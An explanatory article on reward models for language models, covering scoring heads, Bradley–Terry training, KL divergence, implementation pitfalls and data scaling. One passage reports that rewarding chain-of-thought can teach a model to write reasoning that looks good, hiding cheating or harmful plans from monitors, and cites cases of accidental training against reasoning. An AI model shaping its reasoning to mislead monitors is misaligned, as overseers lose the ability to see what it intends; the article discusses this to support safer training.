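# Reward models for language models: scoring responses, training on the scores, and best-of-n selection

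## Queries, responses and scores

A reward model is a computer model that takes a query and a response to it and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly to build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Methods that improve a language model by trial and error need a number to maximise, and a reward model provides one for qualities that no formula measures, such as whether an explanation is clear or a summary is fair.

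The approach began outside language, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's judgments of short video clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to text. It reached the wider public in ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge responses, a reward model learns from the judgments, and the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still counts RLHF as a core stage of finishing a language model, though now one of several.

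### A language model as a source of responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce a response, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.6 given the first, the two-token response has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

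The query, x, is the text the model has to answer (many papers call it the prompt), and the response, y, is the text it produces. A language model can then be described as a policy, which in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour through trial and reward, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the query, the action is the whole response, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to query x. Lambert notes that this problem is less open-ended than those reinforcement learning usually deals with. A thermostat that switches the heater on, for example, changes the room in which it must act next. In the standard setup for language models, by contrast, an episode is one query and one response, and the next query comes from a list regardless of the response.

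Because responses are drawn at random, the same query can produce different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a case from May 2025 with DeepSeek-V3, then a leading openly available model. The model was asked three times for one man's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong. A single response therefore gives little information about a policy, and describing the policy requires the range of its responses and their probabilities.

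Take the query "In what year did the Titanic sink?" and suppose, with invented numbers, that only four responses are possible.

| Response | Content | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vague: "the early 1900s" | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | short and correct: "1912" | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | long and confident, with the wrong year | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | off topic | 0.1 | −1 |

The probabilities come from the reference model, which is the language model before any training on scores. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by present standards. Today the reference model is usually one that has already learned from examples how to follow instructions.

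The example with four responses is a drastic simplification. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible strings even for the 24-token continuations in some of the 2019 experiments. Nobody can list them all with their probabilities, so researchers draw samples and average over them.

### From a response to a number

A reward function, r(x, y), is any rule that maps a query and a response to one number. The last column of the table is a reward function for a single query. To find the average score of a policy, one weights each score by the probability of the response:

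0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6

Over many draws, the reference model's responses have an average score of about 0.6. Two thirds of that comes from C, although the model produces C only one time in five. With more than one query, the average is taken over the queries as well.

A score of 2 has no meaning by itself, because the human judgments behind most reward models determine only the differences between scores. The zero point is arbitrary, and each research team chooses its own. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their scores so that the reference model's responses had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set zero at the average score of summaries written by people. Subtracting 0.6 from every score in the table would give the reference model an average of 0 without changing the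 order of the four responses or the gaps between them.

The number also covers the response as a whole. Stiennon and colleagues scored a summary only once it was complete, and the score does not show which sentence earned it. C may have scored 2 because of its length, its tone or some detail about the iceberg.

### Why the reward function has to be learned

For some tasks, a person can write the reward function by hand. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Writing a reward function is almost as easy for questions with a fixed answer. If the answer is 1912, a rule could give 1 to every response that contains "1912". That rule would also give 1 to "certainly not 1912", but a stricter rule could fix this. Where such a check exists, as in mathematics, developers now often use it directly as the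 reward.

Most queries come with nothing to check a response against. Summarisation researchers long relied on ROUGE, which automatically counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues call it a rough proxy for quality and cite several earlier papers that criticised it for agreeing poorly with human judgment.

People can judge such things without a rule, and Christiano and colleagues built their method on this ability. Someone may recognise a well-scrambled egg on sight but be unable to define it in terms of a robot's sensor readings. They may also recognise the right movement in a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, but be unable to demonstrate it. With about an hour of human feedback, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

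People cannot judge every response produced in training. One training run in the 2019 experiments on text used two million responses. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each a second or two long. At that pace, two million judgments would take roughly 1,700 to 2,800 hours, and reading a news article and its summary takes much longer than watching a clip. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 human comparisons for their style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. (A comparison is a record that a judge preferred one response to another for the same query; here the judges picked the best of four.) The reward model predicted how people would judge the responses that no one had looked at.

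A reward model is a reward function fitted to data. It is usually a language model that outputs a number. *RRC* (2026) lists this as one of the two mainstream types today, along with models that write their verdict as text. Lambert counts the use of a learned reward function among the main departures from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment. Designers who use a reward model have much more control over what earns a high score, but they also have another complicated component to build.

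### Two uses of the scores

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) name reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection as the two typical ways to use a reward model.

In training, developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A single response sampled from the new policy then scores higher on average than one sampled from the reference model.

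Best-of-n selection does not change the language model. The model generates n responses to the query, the reward model scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Each new query requires generating and scoring another n responses.

### How far a policy has moved

Under either use, the responses that people receive no longer follow the reference model's probabilities. The usual measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π, a reference model π_ref and a single query x, it is

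KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all y of π(y | x) × ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, with each response weighted by its new probability. Its unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

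Sort the Titanic responses into two groups, C and everything else. The reference model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that training raises C to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the others:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235 ≈ 0.22 nats

The figure for all four responses is the same if A, B and D keep their proportions to one another. A policy that always answered C would be ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, from the reference model.

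KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the reference model first, the same example gives 0.19. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although researchers often call it "KL distance". With the new policy first, as here, the divergence is large when the new policy puts much of its probability on responses that were very rare under the reference model.

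Nobody can compute the sum over 10¹¹³ possible strings, so researchers estimate it. They draw responses from the new policy, compute the logarithm of each response's probability under both models, and average the differences. Ziegler and colleagues steered one small policy towards a divergence of 8 nats. At that divergence, a typical response from the policy is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as it was under the reference model. They monitored the divergence because the reward model had been trained on responses much like the reference model's, and its scores were less reliable for other kinds of text.

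KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, whether for better or worse, so it would also rise if the policy drifted towards D, the off-topic reply. Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can move a long way without scoring any higher, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

### The score and true quality

The score should measure a response's true quality, but in the Titanic table C has the highest score even though it gives the wrong year. Anyone who knows the date would rank B first. In the two-group calculation, C's probability rises to 0.5 and the others shrink in proportion. This raises the average score from 0.6 to about 1.13 but lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.19.

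Judges who do not look up a date may well like a long, confident answer that gets it wrong, and a reward model fitted to their judgments will then score such answers highly. Errors can arise because the reward model predicts the judges' opinions poorly or because the judges reward something other than what the developers intended.

Ziegler and colleagues found that their hired judges gave high marks to summaries that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four responses, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the judges on 46% of summaries and 38% of texts meant to sound positive, where guessing would give 25%. They warned that approval from the same pool of judges shows only that the model has fitted those judges' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues responded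 by instructing and supervising their judges more closely. Their judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement among the researchers. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because each choice was between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%.

An experiment on reward models needs a measure of true quality that does not come from the reward model under study. This measure is often human judgment against a stated criterion. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had people judge how faithfully a summary conveys the original post to a reader who sees only the summary. Careful measurement takes many such judgments, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with six billion parameters, as the measure of true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A model used this way is called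 a gold reward model. It can grade any number of responses at little cost, but it is fitted to human judgments, so an experiment that relies on it cannot detect the mistakes it shares with the people who made those judgments.

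## From text predictor to reward model (from 2017)

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 scored behaviour moment by moment. For a simulated robot, a neural network computed each score from the current sensor readings and the robot's action. For an Atari game, it used the four most recent observations. A clip's score was the sum of the scores for its moments. The policy acted and trained on the current scores while people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour and a third process refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

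In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on an existing set of human ratings of news summaries. The set covered 500 articles, each with one summary written by a person and four by programs. Five people had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The reward model used BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of continuing it, to produce one vector for the article and one for the summary. A small neural network then turned the two vectors into a score. They trained only this small network, partly because 2,500 summaries was a small dataset for adjusting BERT itself.

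The learned reward agreed with human ratings more closely than ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.51, against 0.26 to 0.29 for the ROUGE variants, even though the reward model had no human-written summary to compare with. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Böhm and colleagues then trained a program that builds summaries from the article's sentences. Five readers gave its summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems, even though its ROUGE scores were lower. The test covered only 30 articles.

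Ziegler and colleagues, working at the same time, fed the query and response together through a single network and trained all of it. For summarization, this meant the network could use the article while processing each word of the summary, whereas Böhm's model had to compress the article into one vector before processing the summary with it.

### One scoring pass

Ziegler and colleagues took GPT-2, a network trained to predict the next token, and changed its last step so that it outputs a score.

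1. A program joins the query and the response in a fixed template. For summaries, the template was the post, then "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), then the summary.
2. It splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 and looks up a vector of 1,280 numbers for each one.
3. The vectors pass through 36 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A 500-token post with a 75-token summary leaves about 575 vectors, or 736,000 numbers.
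4. The program keeps the vector at the last token, h, and ignores the rest.
5. It multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the products:

r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀h₁₂₈₀

In an example with invented numbers, the vectors have three entries and the weights are (1, 0.4, 0.5). The pass over the Titanic question and the answer "1912" ends in the vector (0.6, −0.5, 1.2), so the score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1. The pass over the same question and the long answer with the wrong year ends in (1.4, 0.5, 0.8), so the score is 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.

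A text predictor runs the same computation up to the last step. It then multiplies h by a separate set of 1,280 weights for every token in the vocabulary, about 64 million weights in total, and converts the 50,257 results into probabilities for the next token. The reward model instead has a single set of 1,280 weights, which researchers call a scalar head. This adds about one weight for every 600,000 in the 774-million-weight network. Everything else comes from the language model, so the reward model does not have to learn English from a few thousand human judgments.

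The weights in the head start out random, so the first scores mean nothing. Training on comparisons then adjusts the head and the layers beneath it. Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's initial weights and the order of the data both affected the result, so they trained each reward model from three to ten random starts and kept the one that best predicted judgments they had set aside. Each reward model began as a language model that had already learned to write summaries from human examples.

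The policy and the reward model start from the same network, so a single network with two heads could serve as both and save computation. Ziegler and colleagues tried this several times without success. They had far fewer human judgments for training the reward model than responses for training the policy. To keep the shared network good at scoring, they would have had to train it on the same judgments so many times that it memorised them.

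### Finding the last token

In GPT-2 and its successors, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that point. In the answer "1912, or perhaps 1913", the vector at "1912" is unaffected by the doubt that follows. Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole query and response. In BERT, each vector can depend on the text both before and after it, so Böhm and colleagues could use the vector at a marker placed at the start.

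A program can apply the head at any token, but the results before the end are of little use. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available models. (PPO is the algorithm that trains the policy.) They ended every response with a special token, the end marker, and took the score there. For one summary that closes with "leave me alone?", their reward model gave these numbers at the last five tokens:

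| Token | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| "?" | 0.24 |
| end marker | 0.65 |

Training had tied only the final score to human judgment, so the four-point rise when the word "alone" and a question mark were added did not measure an improvement in the summary. Huang and colleagues found that the scores before the end marker were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined.

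A program that picks the wrong token will therefore still return a number, usually without an error message. Padding is a common cause of this mistake. Software processes many texts at once and fills the shorter ones up to equal length with meaningless padding tokens. If a text of ten tokens is padded on the right to sixteen, its last real token is in the tenth position. The short program that Lambert gives in *Lecture 2*, slides from a course on RLHF, finds this position by counting the real tokens. But if another part of the software puts the padding on the left, the tenth position holds the fourth real token, and the score reflects only the first four tokens of the text. Left padding is normal when a model generates text, because the new tokens have to follow directly on the query, so the same system may use both kinds of padding.

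Huang and colleagues instead located the end by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place. This fails if one token serves as both padding and end marker, which is a common shortcut. The search then stops at the end marker and steps back to the question mark, so the summary above scores 0.24 instead of 0.65. Huang and colleagues give another reason to avoid the shortcut. When a language model learns from example summaries, the software skips the padding, so it would skip the end marker too and the model would never learn to stop.

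Texts that are too long cause a different problem, because cutting the joined text at a fixed length may remove the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues instead shortened the post, at a line break, until it fitted into 512 tokens. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a post of 519 tokens loses its last paragraph and shrinks to 449. This protects the response, but if the summary includes a detail from the missing paragraph, the reward model has no way to distinguish it from an invented one.

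Some responses have no proper ending because the policy reached its length limit. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write a fixed number of tokens, then cut the text before showing it to people. They cut story continuations at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and summaries at a line break between tokens 55 and 75. During training, they gave any text without such a point a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues gave the same score to summaries without the end marker, because their reward model had learned to score only finished ones.

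The template can also cause errors. Chat models use special markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end, and Lambert shows that these markers differ between model families. Even a small mismatch can break training. In a reward model, the wrong markers change the tokens and therefore the vector at the end, so the same words can receive a different score. In one template on Lambert's slides, a line break follows each end marker and so becomes the last real token. This does no harm as long as training and later use treat it the same way. A template can also add the marker that opens the next reply, which a model needs before it writes. If the template still adds this marker during scoring, the program reads the score from the start of an empty reply.

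### Zero and scale

The fixed score of −1 is a penalty only if ordinary responses score higher. If they averaged −5, a score of −1 would reward the policy for failing to finish. Ziegler and colleagues chose a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for the reference model's scores, so −1 is one standard deviation below that model's average.

Rescaling subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. The scores for the reference model's Titanic responses have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.92 (the variance is 0.84). The vague answer moves from 0 to −0.65, the correct one from 1 to 0.44, the confident wrong one from 2 to 1.53, and the off-topic one from −1 to −1.75.

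Ziegler and colleagues needed a stable scale for the scores because, in their main summarisation runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random head. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the reference model. If one retrained reward model had spread its scores twice as widely as the last, the penalty would have counted for half as much relative to the scores.

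Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores, without rescaling them, so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The gap between two scores therefore still gave the odds that a judge would prefer one response to the other, as it had in training. A gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1 (e^0.5), or a 62% chance. Ziegler and colleagues divided the scores by their standard deviation across the reference model's responses. A gap of 1 then means one standard deviation, and the odds depend on how large that deviation was before the division.

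Neither method makes scores for different queries comparable. The judges compare responses to the same query, and the reward model learns only from the differences. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the query alone, and add it to every score:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A reward model could add five points to the score of every answer about the Titanic and none to any recipe, and it would fit the comparisons equally well, because each comparison is between responses to the same query. Applying one shift and one scale to the whole dataset cannot remove such differences. A score of 3 for a Titanic answer and 1 for a recipe therefore does not show that the Titanic answer is better. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it ranks responses to one query. Christiano and colleagues compared clips that generally began in different situations, so their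 comparisons did constrain how the scores of different situations relate to each other.

Researchers sometimes compare scores across queries anyway. Stiennon and colleagues removed some human-written summaries from their data, for example because they were very short or very long. They later reported that the reward model scored these summaries more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, and took this as confirmation that the removed summaries were worse. But the two groups summarized different posts, so part of the gap could come from the posts.

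Scores from two separately trained reward models are also hard to compare. Rescaling gives both sets of scores the same mean and spread on the reference model's responses, but the two models can still rank the same responses differently. A response that scores 2 under one model may be worse than a response that scores 1 under the other.

### The answer alone, or the reasoning too

The developer also decides what text goes into the template. The query can be a whole conversation, with all earlier messages joined into one sequence. It has become less clear what counts as the response, because many current models write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before the final answer. The reward model can receive both or only the answer.

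A reward model that sees both the reasoning and the answer could in principle tell a sound derivation from a lucky guess. The objection is that training would then also reward reasoning for how it looks. Developers read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful, and this is harder when the model has learned to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

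In software terms, this means removing the reasoning before the scoring pass. OpenAI's Harmony format, which Lambert describes, makes that easier by putting the reasoning, tool calls and final answer into separate labelled channels. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several cases in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, exposed the reasoning to the reward function by mistake. By Anthropic's account, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error of the same kind had affected Opus 4.6 on a much smaller scale, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after that first error. The reports concern the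 reward function as a whole, which may include checks other than a reward model.

Training still affects reasoning that is hidden from the reward model. The policy produces the reasoning and the answer as one sequence of tokens, and if the answer scores well, training usually makes the whole sequence more probable. Reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common, whether or not it is honest. Leaving the reasoning out of the template only removes the direct reward for reasoning that reads well.

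### One output or several

The scalar head design from 2019 has lasted, and Lambert still describes it as the most common. Unlike a reward model that writes out an assessment, it needs only one pass through the network to score a response, so scoring millions of responses takes relatively little compute.

A single score doesn't show the trade-offs behind it. Ziegler and colleagues observed that a judge choosing among flawed summaries has to weigh accuracy against grammar, repetition and coverage, and that even conscientious judges find it hard to do this consistently. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, but they used these ratings only to evaluate the finished summaries, and their reward model still produced a single score.

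A reward model can score several qualities separately if its head has a set of weights for each. With vectors of length 1,280, four qualities take 5,120 weights. Training and best-of-n selection still need a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores, most simply as a weighted average. Suppose one output measures accuracy and another thoroughness, and the correct Titanic answer gets 2 and 0 while the confident wrong one gets −1 and 5. With equal weights, the averages are 1 and 2, so the wrong answer scores higher. If accuracy counts for 80%, they are 1.6 and 0.2, and the correct answer scores higher. The developer can change the weighting without retraining the reward model.

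When the weights are fixed, the extra outputs do not let the reward model express anything new. A weighted average of linear outputs is itself linear, so a single head with suitably averaged parameters would give the same totals. The extra outputs are useful because the training data can teach each quality separately and people can inspect the parts of a score. If the weights vary with the query, so that accuracy counts for more in a factual question than in a poem, a single linear head can no longer reproduce the totals. In both cases, the outputs need comparable scales. If thoroughness scores vary ten times as widely as accuracy scores, thoroughness will decide most cases even when accuracy has 80% of the weight.

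Böhm and colleagues tested an early reward with two parts. It multiplied the similarity between the summary's sentences and the article's by 0.85, then subtracted 0.15 times a measure of repetition within the summary. At best it reached 0.40 against the human ratings, while their reward with a single learned output reached 0.51. Both parts were crude because they measured only how similar sentences were. The raters had judged redundancy separately, but Böhm and colleagues used only the ratings of overall quality.

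## Fitting the score to human comparisons (from 2019)

Böhm and colleagues had started from ratings of single summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also tried asking people for absolute scores, but found in early experiments that people could not make fine distinctions consistently this way. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores, so they asked judges only which response was best.

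Absolute grades also need a standard that all judges share. Suppose one judge grades two answers 7 and 5, and another grades them 5 and 3. They agree on which is better, but the first gives the worse answer the same grade that the second gives the better one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used only comparisons because they saw no practical way to hold their judges, who included both people and language models, to one scale.

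### From a choice to a loss

A comparison names a winner but gives no score. To get from one to the other, researchers use a model of paired choices that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins is its share of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert sets out how this becomes a training rule. Write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative:

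P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by e^r₁. The sigmoid function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over the comparisons, and its logarithm is a sum. With the sign reversed, so that smaller is better, each comparison contributes

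loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_win) − r(x, y_lose) )

The logarithm in the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If one reward model gives the recorded winners of two comparisons probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the average probability is 0.5 for both models, but the average loss is 0.69 for the first and 2.31 for the second.

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted preference is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with a score, has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.17 and the gradient 0.69 in the opposite direction.

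| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted preference for the winner | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training changes scores indirectly, by changing the model's weights. In the three-number example from the previous section, the head's weights were (1, 0.4, 0.5). The correct Titanic answer had the vector (0.6, −0.5, 1.2) and scored 1, and the confident wrong one had (1.4, 0.5, 0.8) and scored 2. Suppose a judge who knows the date picks the correct answer. The predicted preference for it was only σ(−1) = 0.27, so the gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.73. The head's weights move along the difference between the two vectors, (−0.8, −1.0, 0.4). With a step size of 0.1, they become about (0.94, 0.33, 0.53). The scores are now 1.04 and 1.90, and the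 predicted preference for the correct answer has risen to 0.30. In a real reward model, the layers below the head change too. The scores of other responses with similar vectors also shift, so a few thousand judgments can affect the scores of responses that nobody has judged.

If 100 judges compare the same two responses and 69 choose the first, the scores settle at a gap of 0.8. At that gap, 69 judgments each push the scores apart with size 0.31 and 31 each push them together with size 0.69, so the two totals are equal. If all 100 choose the first response, no judgment pushes the scores together, and the gap grows as long as training continues. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one judgment, so the reward model has to infer the odds from similar pairs. It can also memorise the judgments. To avoid this, Ziegler and colleagues went through their data only once, and according to Lambert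 a single pass is still the most common practice.

The fitted gap measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone will choose a paragraph without a spelling mistake over the same paragraph with one, so the gap is large even though the mistake matters little. If half the judges miss a wrong dose in a medical answer, the gap may be small. Some datasets record how strongly the judge preferred the winner, and Meta used these ratings for its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin from the gap inside σ. With a margin of 1, the scores 1.2 and 0.4 give σ(−0.2) = 0.45 and a loss of 0.80, so training continues to widen the gap. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the models and data grew.

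### More than two responses at once

Reading a long post takes a judge more time than choosing between short summaries of it, so Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses for each query. Their loss extends the same model to four strengths:

loss = −ln( e^r_best / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄) )

(The formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign.) The four Titanic answers score 0, 1, 2 and −1, so their strengths are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 0.37. If the judge picks the short correct answer, to which the reward model gave a probability of 2.72 / 11.48 = 0.24, the loss is 1.44. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's score up by 0.76 and the other three down by their own probabilities: 0.64 for the confident wrong answer, 0.09 for the vague one and 0.03 for the off-topic one. Most of the reduction falls on the answer the reward model had wrongly favoured. The judge's choice gives no information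 about how the three losers rank against each other.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a full ranking as a series of choices and multiplies their probabilities. With four responses, the choices are the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Lambert names the Starling models as an early example of its use.

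OpenAI used a different method for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. As Lambert describes it, judges ranked four to nine responses to each query, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Those pairs are far from independent, since each of the nine responses appears in eight of them. The reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate comparisons, so they put all the pairs from one query into the same training step and averaged their losses. A query with nine responses then counted no more than a query with four. This also saves computation, because scoring all 36 pairs takes nine passes instead of the 72 needed to handle each pair separately.

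### The missing zero point

As the previous section showed, adding an amount c(x) to every score for a query leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The loss depends only on these differences, so it doesn't change either. The same is true of the four-way version, where each strength is multiplied by e^{c(x)}, which cancels between the numerator and denominator.

The gradients on the two scores in a comparison always add up to zero (here +0.31 for one response and −0.31 for the other), so no comparison directly pushes all of a query's scores up or down together. The scores may still move together because all queries share the same weights. The overall level of a query's scores is a by-product of the starting weights and of training on other queries.

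A developer who sets a cut-off, such as showing no answer that scores below 0, therefore relies on a number that the data doesn't determine. The cut-off may block good answers to one query and let through bad answers to another. Gaps between scores are safer to compare across queries, since under the model a gap of 0.8 predicts a 69% preference for any query. One remedy is to measure each response against others for the same query. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this when training a policy, by scoring a group of responses to one query, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Another remedy is to label each response as right or wrong, as in what Lambert calls an outcome reward model. A score can then stand for the log-odds of being right, and 0 means an even chance.

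### How much the judges agree

All of this fits the scores to the judges' choices, whether or not those choices are good. The first section showed how often Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with their hired judges and with one another. Some of that disagreement arose because all four responses were often samples from one policy, so many were nearly equal in quality.

Random mistakes by judges usually shrink the gap between two responses' scores without reversing their order. Suppose careful judges would prefer one response 90% of the time, but hurried judges record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The recorded preference falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. The better response still scores higher, but it takes more comparisons to establish this. If the hurried judges err mainly by choosing the more confident answer, their mistakes can reverse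 the order, and more data of the same kind then reinforces the error.

Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. On pairs of news summaries, two judges hired by Stiennon and colleagues agreed 66.9% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with a judge 66.5% of the time, nearly matching a second judge. A better model might agree more often, because a second judge makes mistakes, whereas a perfect predictor would always pick the summary that most judges favour. If each judge picks that summary 79% of the time on every pair, two judges agree on 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% of pairs, and the perfect predictor matches a single judge on 79%. If the judges are instead unanimous on a third of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, two judges still agree on 67% of pairs, but the perfect predictor also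 matches a single judge on only 67%. The agreement rate alone does not determine where the limit lies between 67% and 79%.

### More comparisons and larger models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how data and model size affect a reward model's accuracy by training seven models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out judgments by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. They would have needed roughly three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size, and collecting each batch required paid judges and supervision.

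These results cover one task and one pool of judges. By 2025, researchers were using hundreds of times more comparisons, and their findings depend on the data source and the test.

Wang and colleagues used votes on public forums instead of paid judges. For each question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they drew two replies and took the one with more net votes as the winner. They trained networks of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In an earlier trial with 800,000 comparisons from each forum, Stack Exchange gave better results than Reddit or Quora on every set of tests. A reward model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well on general human preferences as one trained on votes from the whole site, so a large part of what it learned was not tied to the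 subject.

They then measured the loss on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources. On tests with planted faults, such as factual errors or fluent answers that miss the question, the loss fell steadily with more data for networks of every size. On questions with a known answer, more data did not improve the smallest network's results on any test. The 7-billion-parameter network improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter network improved on all of them. On tests based on people's or GPT-4's opinion of which answer is better, more data did not reduce the loss at any size.

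Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges in those opinion tests differ in taste and often reward style, while their reward model relied less on style as it grew. When they corrected for length and formatting, the largest network beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the opinion tests. More data still did not help, and they do not settle why. Training on the votes first was still useful. After further training on about 7,000 careful human comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter network picked the correct program in one coding test 69.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% without the votes. With 800,000 further comparisons instead, the votes added only about one point on the same test.

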